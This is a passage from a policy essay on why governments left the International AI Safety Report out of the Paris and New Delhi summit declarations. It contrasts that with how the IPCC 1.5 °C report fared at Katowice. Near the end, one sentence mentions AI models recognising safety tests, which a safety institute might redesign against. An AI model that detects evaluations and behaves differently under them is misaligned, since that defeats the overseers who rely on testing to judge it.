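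Accounts differ on whether the report was the UK's initiative or mandated by the countries at the summit. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government wrote that countries at Bletchley had "welcomed the UK's initiative". In a later letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons select committee, the science department (DSIT) said the report delivered on "the mandate of the 30 nations" at the summit. Bengio also writes of a mandate from the attending nations.

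Under the UK government's original terms, the UK commissioned the report and other countries supported it, so an official in Paris or New Delhi could reasonably have seen it as a British project that their own government had agreed to help. Nobody had promised the report a place at later summits, and the summits have no permanent body that could have kept such a promise from one host to the next.

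The ban on recommendations made the report harder to use, because it contained no proposals for negotiators to copy into a declaration. Other contributors were free to make recommendations. The Paris statement welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the observatory was in line with recommendations from a consultation before the summit. But the ban can't be the deciding factor, because the UN's climate panel doesn't tell governments what to do either, and climate conferences still respond to its reports by name.

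The lack of an agenda item probably did more harm. Max Tegmark argued in the Taipei Times that the Paris summit should at least have addressed the security concerns raised in the report. Because no chair had to ask governments about those concerns, governments never had to refuse to discuss them, and the report could be left out without anyone deciding to omit it. The New Delhi Declaration has a passage headed "Science", but in the copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), that passage covers using AI for research but not research on AI's risks.

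Governments also never approve the report's text. The climate panel has both government approval and an agenda item, so its experience is a useful test of how much they matter.

### How the climate panel's report fared at Katowice

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for its member governments. Scientists write a long report and a much shorter summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line and by consensus, with the scientists in the room to resist wording that the evidence does not support. The delegates "accept" the long report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without editing it line by line.

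At the Paris climate conference in 2015, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C of global warming. They wanted to know how to close the gap between their pledges and their temperature goals, according to Meyer (2018) in *Science Group Deeply Alarmed by Efforts to Downplay IPCC Special Report*. The panel approved the report's summary in October 2018 in South Korea, where the United States and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. Two months later, governments met for their annual climate conference in Katowice, Poland.

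The dispute began on 8 December, when the conference's scientific advisory body had to agree on its conclusions. REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018) reproduces much of the exchange. The chair, Paul Watkinson, had drafted a paragraph in which governments "noted" the report and "welcomed" the efforts of its experts. The Maldives, speaking for a group of small island states, wanted governments to welcome the report itself. Norway, South Korea, the least developed countries and several other groups agreed. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait insisted on the chair's version.

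The four did not all give the same reason. A State Department spokesman told Scientific American that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement". Russia's delegate was glad to welcome the authors' work but saw no need to welcome the report. Saudi Arabia complained mainly about procedure. Its negotiator, Ayman Shasly, told Carbon Brief that everyone had agreed on a clean text in the negotiating room and that the island states should have objected there. According to Carbon Brief's *COP24* (2018), he also claimed the report had scientific gaps.

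The best argument for welcoming the report was that governments had asked for it. St Kitts and Nevis thought it "ludicrous" that governments could not welcome a document they had requested. Climate Home News' *Climate science on 1.5C erased at UN talks* reports that many others made the same point.

Watkinson suspended the meeting, and delegates argued in a huddle by the platform for more than an hour. He then proposed deleting the sentence that noted the report and keeping only the welcome for the experts' efforts. The report's title would have remained in a footnote. The European Union, Colombia, the Maldives and Ethiopia rejected this. Without consensus, the item went automatically onto the agenda of the next session, in June 2019, under Rule 16 of the conference's procedure.

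The full conference agreed on its own wording a week later. In the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), governments express "appreciation and gratitude" to the IPCC for a report "reflecting the best available science". They welcome its "timely completion" and invite one another to use the information in it. Carbon Brief called this wording "somewhat fudged". C2ES (2018), an American climate policy think tank, notes that a passage summarising the report's key findings was cut during the talks.

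When the item came back in Bonn in June, the island states wanted to include the finding that carbon emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent by 2030, according to the BBC's *UN climate talks*. Saudi Arabia wanted to stress the report's uncertainties. The final text did neither. In the UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming* (2019), governments repeat their thanks and the phrase "best available science", note that they have exchanged views, and declare work on the item complete.

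IISD's *Highlights and images for 27 June 2019* (2019) describes the result as "a razor-thin compromise". Some delegates wore T-shirts with the words "science is not negotiable". IDDRI, a French research institute, wrote that Saudi Arabia and Iran had worked to keep the text procedural and avoid any link to the new national pledges due in 2020.

### What Katowice suggests about the AI report

The IPCC's report had nearly every advantage that the AI report lacked. Governments had formally requested it, approved its summary, and had two months to read it before a meeting where they had to respond to it. They named and praised it, which is the second level of use, but did not repeat any of its findings because a few determined governments objected. Even if the AI report had come out two months before each summit, the summit texts might still have left out its findings.

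The four governments that refused to welcome the climate report were all ready to sign a text that noted it. The worst result on offer was a footnote, which the report's supporters turned down. By contrast, governments in Paris and New Delhi left the AI report out of their texts entirely, and no delegation is known to have complained during the talks.

The agenda item probably accounts for much of this difference. Watkinson had to propose some response to the climate report, so its supporters had wording to improve and its critics had to object in public. When the talks failed, Rule 16 put the item back on the agenda six months later. The AI summits have no comparable procedure, so the governments that promised proposals on risk thresholds in Seoul could let the matter drop in Paris without anyone having to announce it.

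It is harder to tell how much approval contributed. The Maldives appealed to it, reminding delegates that governments "here in this room" had already accepted the report, but the American delegate replied that acceptance and approval did "not imply endorsement of the specific findings". Approving a summary in October evidently did not stop a government from declining to endorse its findings in December. IPCC reports have both approval and an agenda item, so the Katowice case cannot fully separate their effects. The supporters relied at least as much on having requested the report, an argument that governments at the AI summits could also have made, if less forcefully.

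### Would government approval have been worth the price?

Government approval would have given the AI report more standing. A host can treat a document by independent experts as somebody else's project, but that would be more awkward if its own officials had agreed to the wording. Delegates who have argued over a summary for days also know what is in it. And governments would find it harder to claim there was "no evidence" of a danger if they had approved a sentence describing the evidence.

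Government approval could delay the report considerably. Governments requested the 1.5 °C report in December 2015 and approved its summary in October 2018. If the AI report had taken as long after Bletchley, its first edition would have appeared in late August 2026, six months after the New Delhi summit. Most of that time goes into writing and review, and the approval meeting takes about a week. But governments also need the final draft well in advance and a date on which everyone can meet.

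Even a two-month delay matters more in AI than in climate science. The main text of the first report was already nearly eight weeks old at publication, and a round of government approval would have made it older. Governments might reasonably accept a slower report if they were going to act on its findings, but the Katowice climate summit gives little reason to expect that they would.

Approval would also reduce the writers' independence. Bengio's site says the experts had "full discretion over the report's content". If approval worked by consensus, any participating government could block a sentence until the writers changed or removed it. In 2026, the United States commented on drafts but declined to back the report, which came out anyway. Under the IPCC's procedure, Bengio would have had to satisfy the American delegation or publish without an approved summary. The United States might have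 kept backing the report if it had been able to bargain over the text, but the result could have been a weaker account of, say, how little of companies' risk management is compulsory.

An agenda item would be a much smaller demand. Each host could set aside an hour for governments to respond to the report and record their decision, even if only to take note of it. Bengio would keep control of the text. The UN's scientific panel already works roughly this way: it must present its report to governments every year but does not need their approval for the wording. Future hosts would have to agree to this arrangement for the AI report, and some may prefer to use the hour for their own projects.

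### Is a declaration the right place to look?

Looking only at declarations arguably misses most of what a scientific report does, since an official may read the report and change a plan because of it without ever citing it in public. The report's promoters did not promise it a place in the declarations, and their stated aims did not require one. Before Seoul, the UK government spoke only of informing discussions, as did the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report before New Delhi. In its letter to Onwurah, DSIT described the report as an evidence base for policymakers around the world.

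The climate case supports the objection. After the 1.5 °C report came out, British ministers asked their official climate advisers to reconsider the country's emissions target. A law committing the country to net zero emissions by 2050 came into force on 27 June 2019, the same day delegates in Bonn closed their discussion of the report with little more than thanks. Anyone who judged the report's reach by the Bonn text would have missed the British response.

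The British law can be traced because ministers wrote down what they had asked for and why. Comparable evidence for the AI report would be a ministry's briefing papers, or comments on a draft law, that cite one of the report's findings. Another example would be a safety institute redesigning a test so that models are less likely to recognise it, and giving the 2026 edition as the reason. Even then, one would have to rule out that the institute's staff had learned of the problem from the original research, since the report contains no new studies.

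It is plausible that the report influenced governments' decisions without being mentioned in the declarations, but this is largely untested, and there does not seem to be a published study based on interviews with the Expert Advisory Panel. The panel has only about 30 members, who are already supposed to share the findings at home. A researcher could ask each of them who received the report, which meetings discussed it and what anyone did differently afterwards. If most could name a decision, the omissions in Paris and New Delhi would matter much less. The declarations would look like a fair measure of the report's influence if most members had only forwarded the report and heard nothing more.

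Using the report without naming it also favours governments that already have the means to use it. The UK has an institute of specialists and does not need a declaration to learn of the report. A small ministry with no nominee on the panel and nobody assigned to follow AI research is more likely to learn of it from a summit. Most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration had no nominee.
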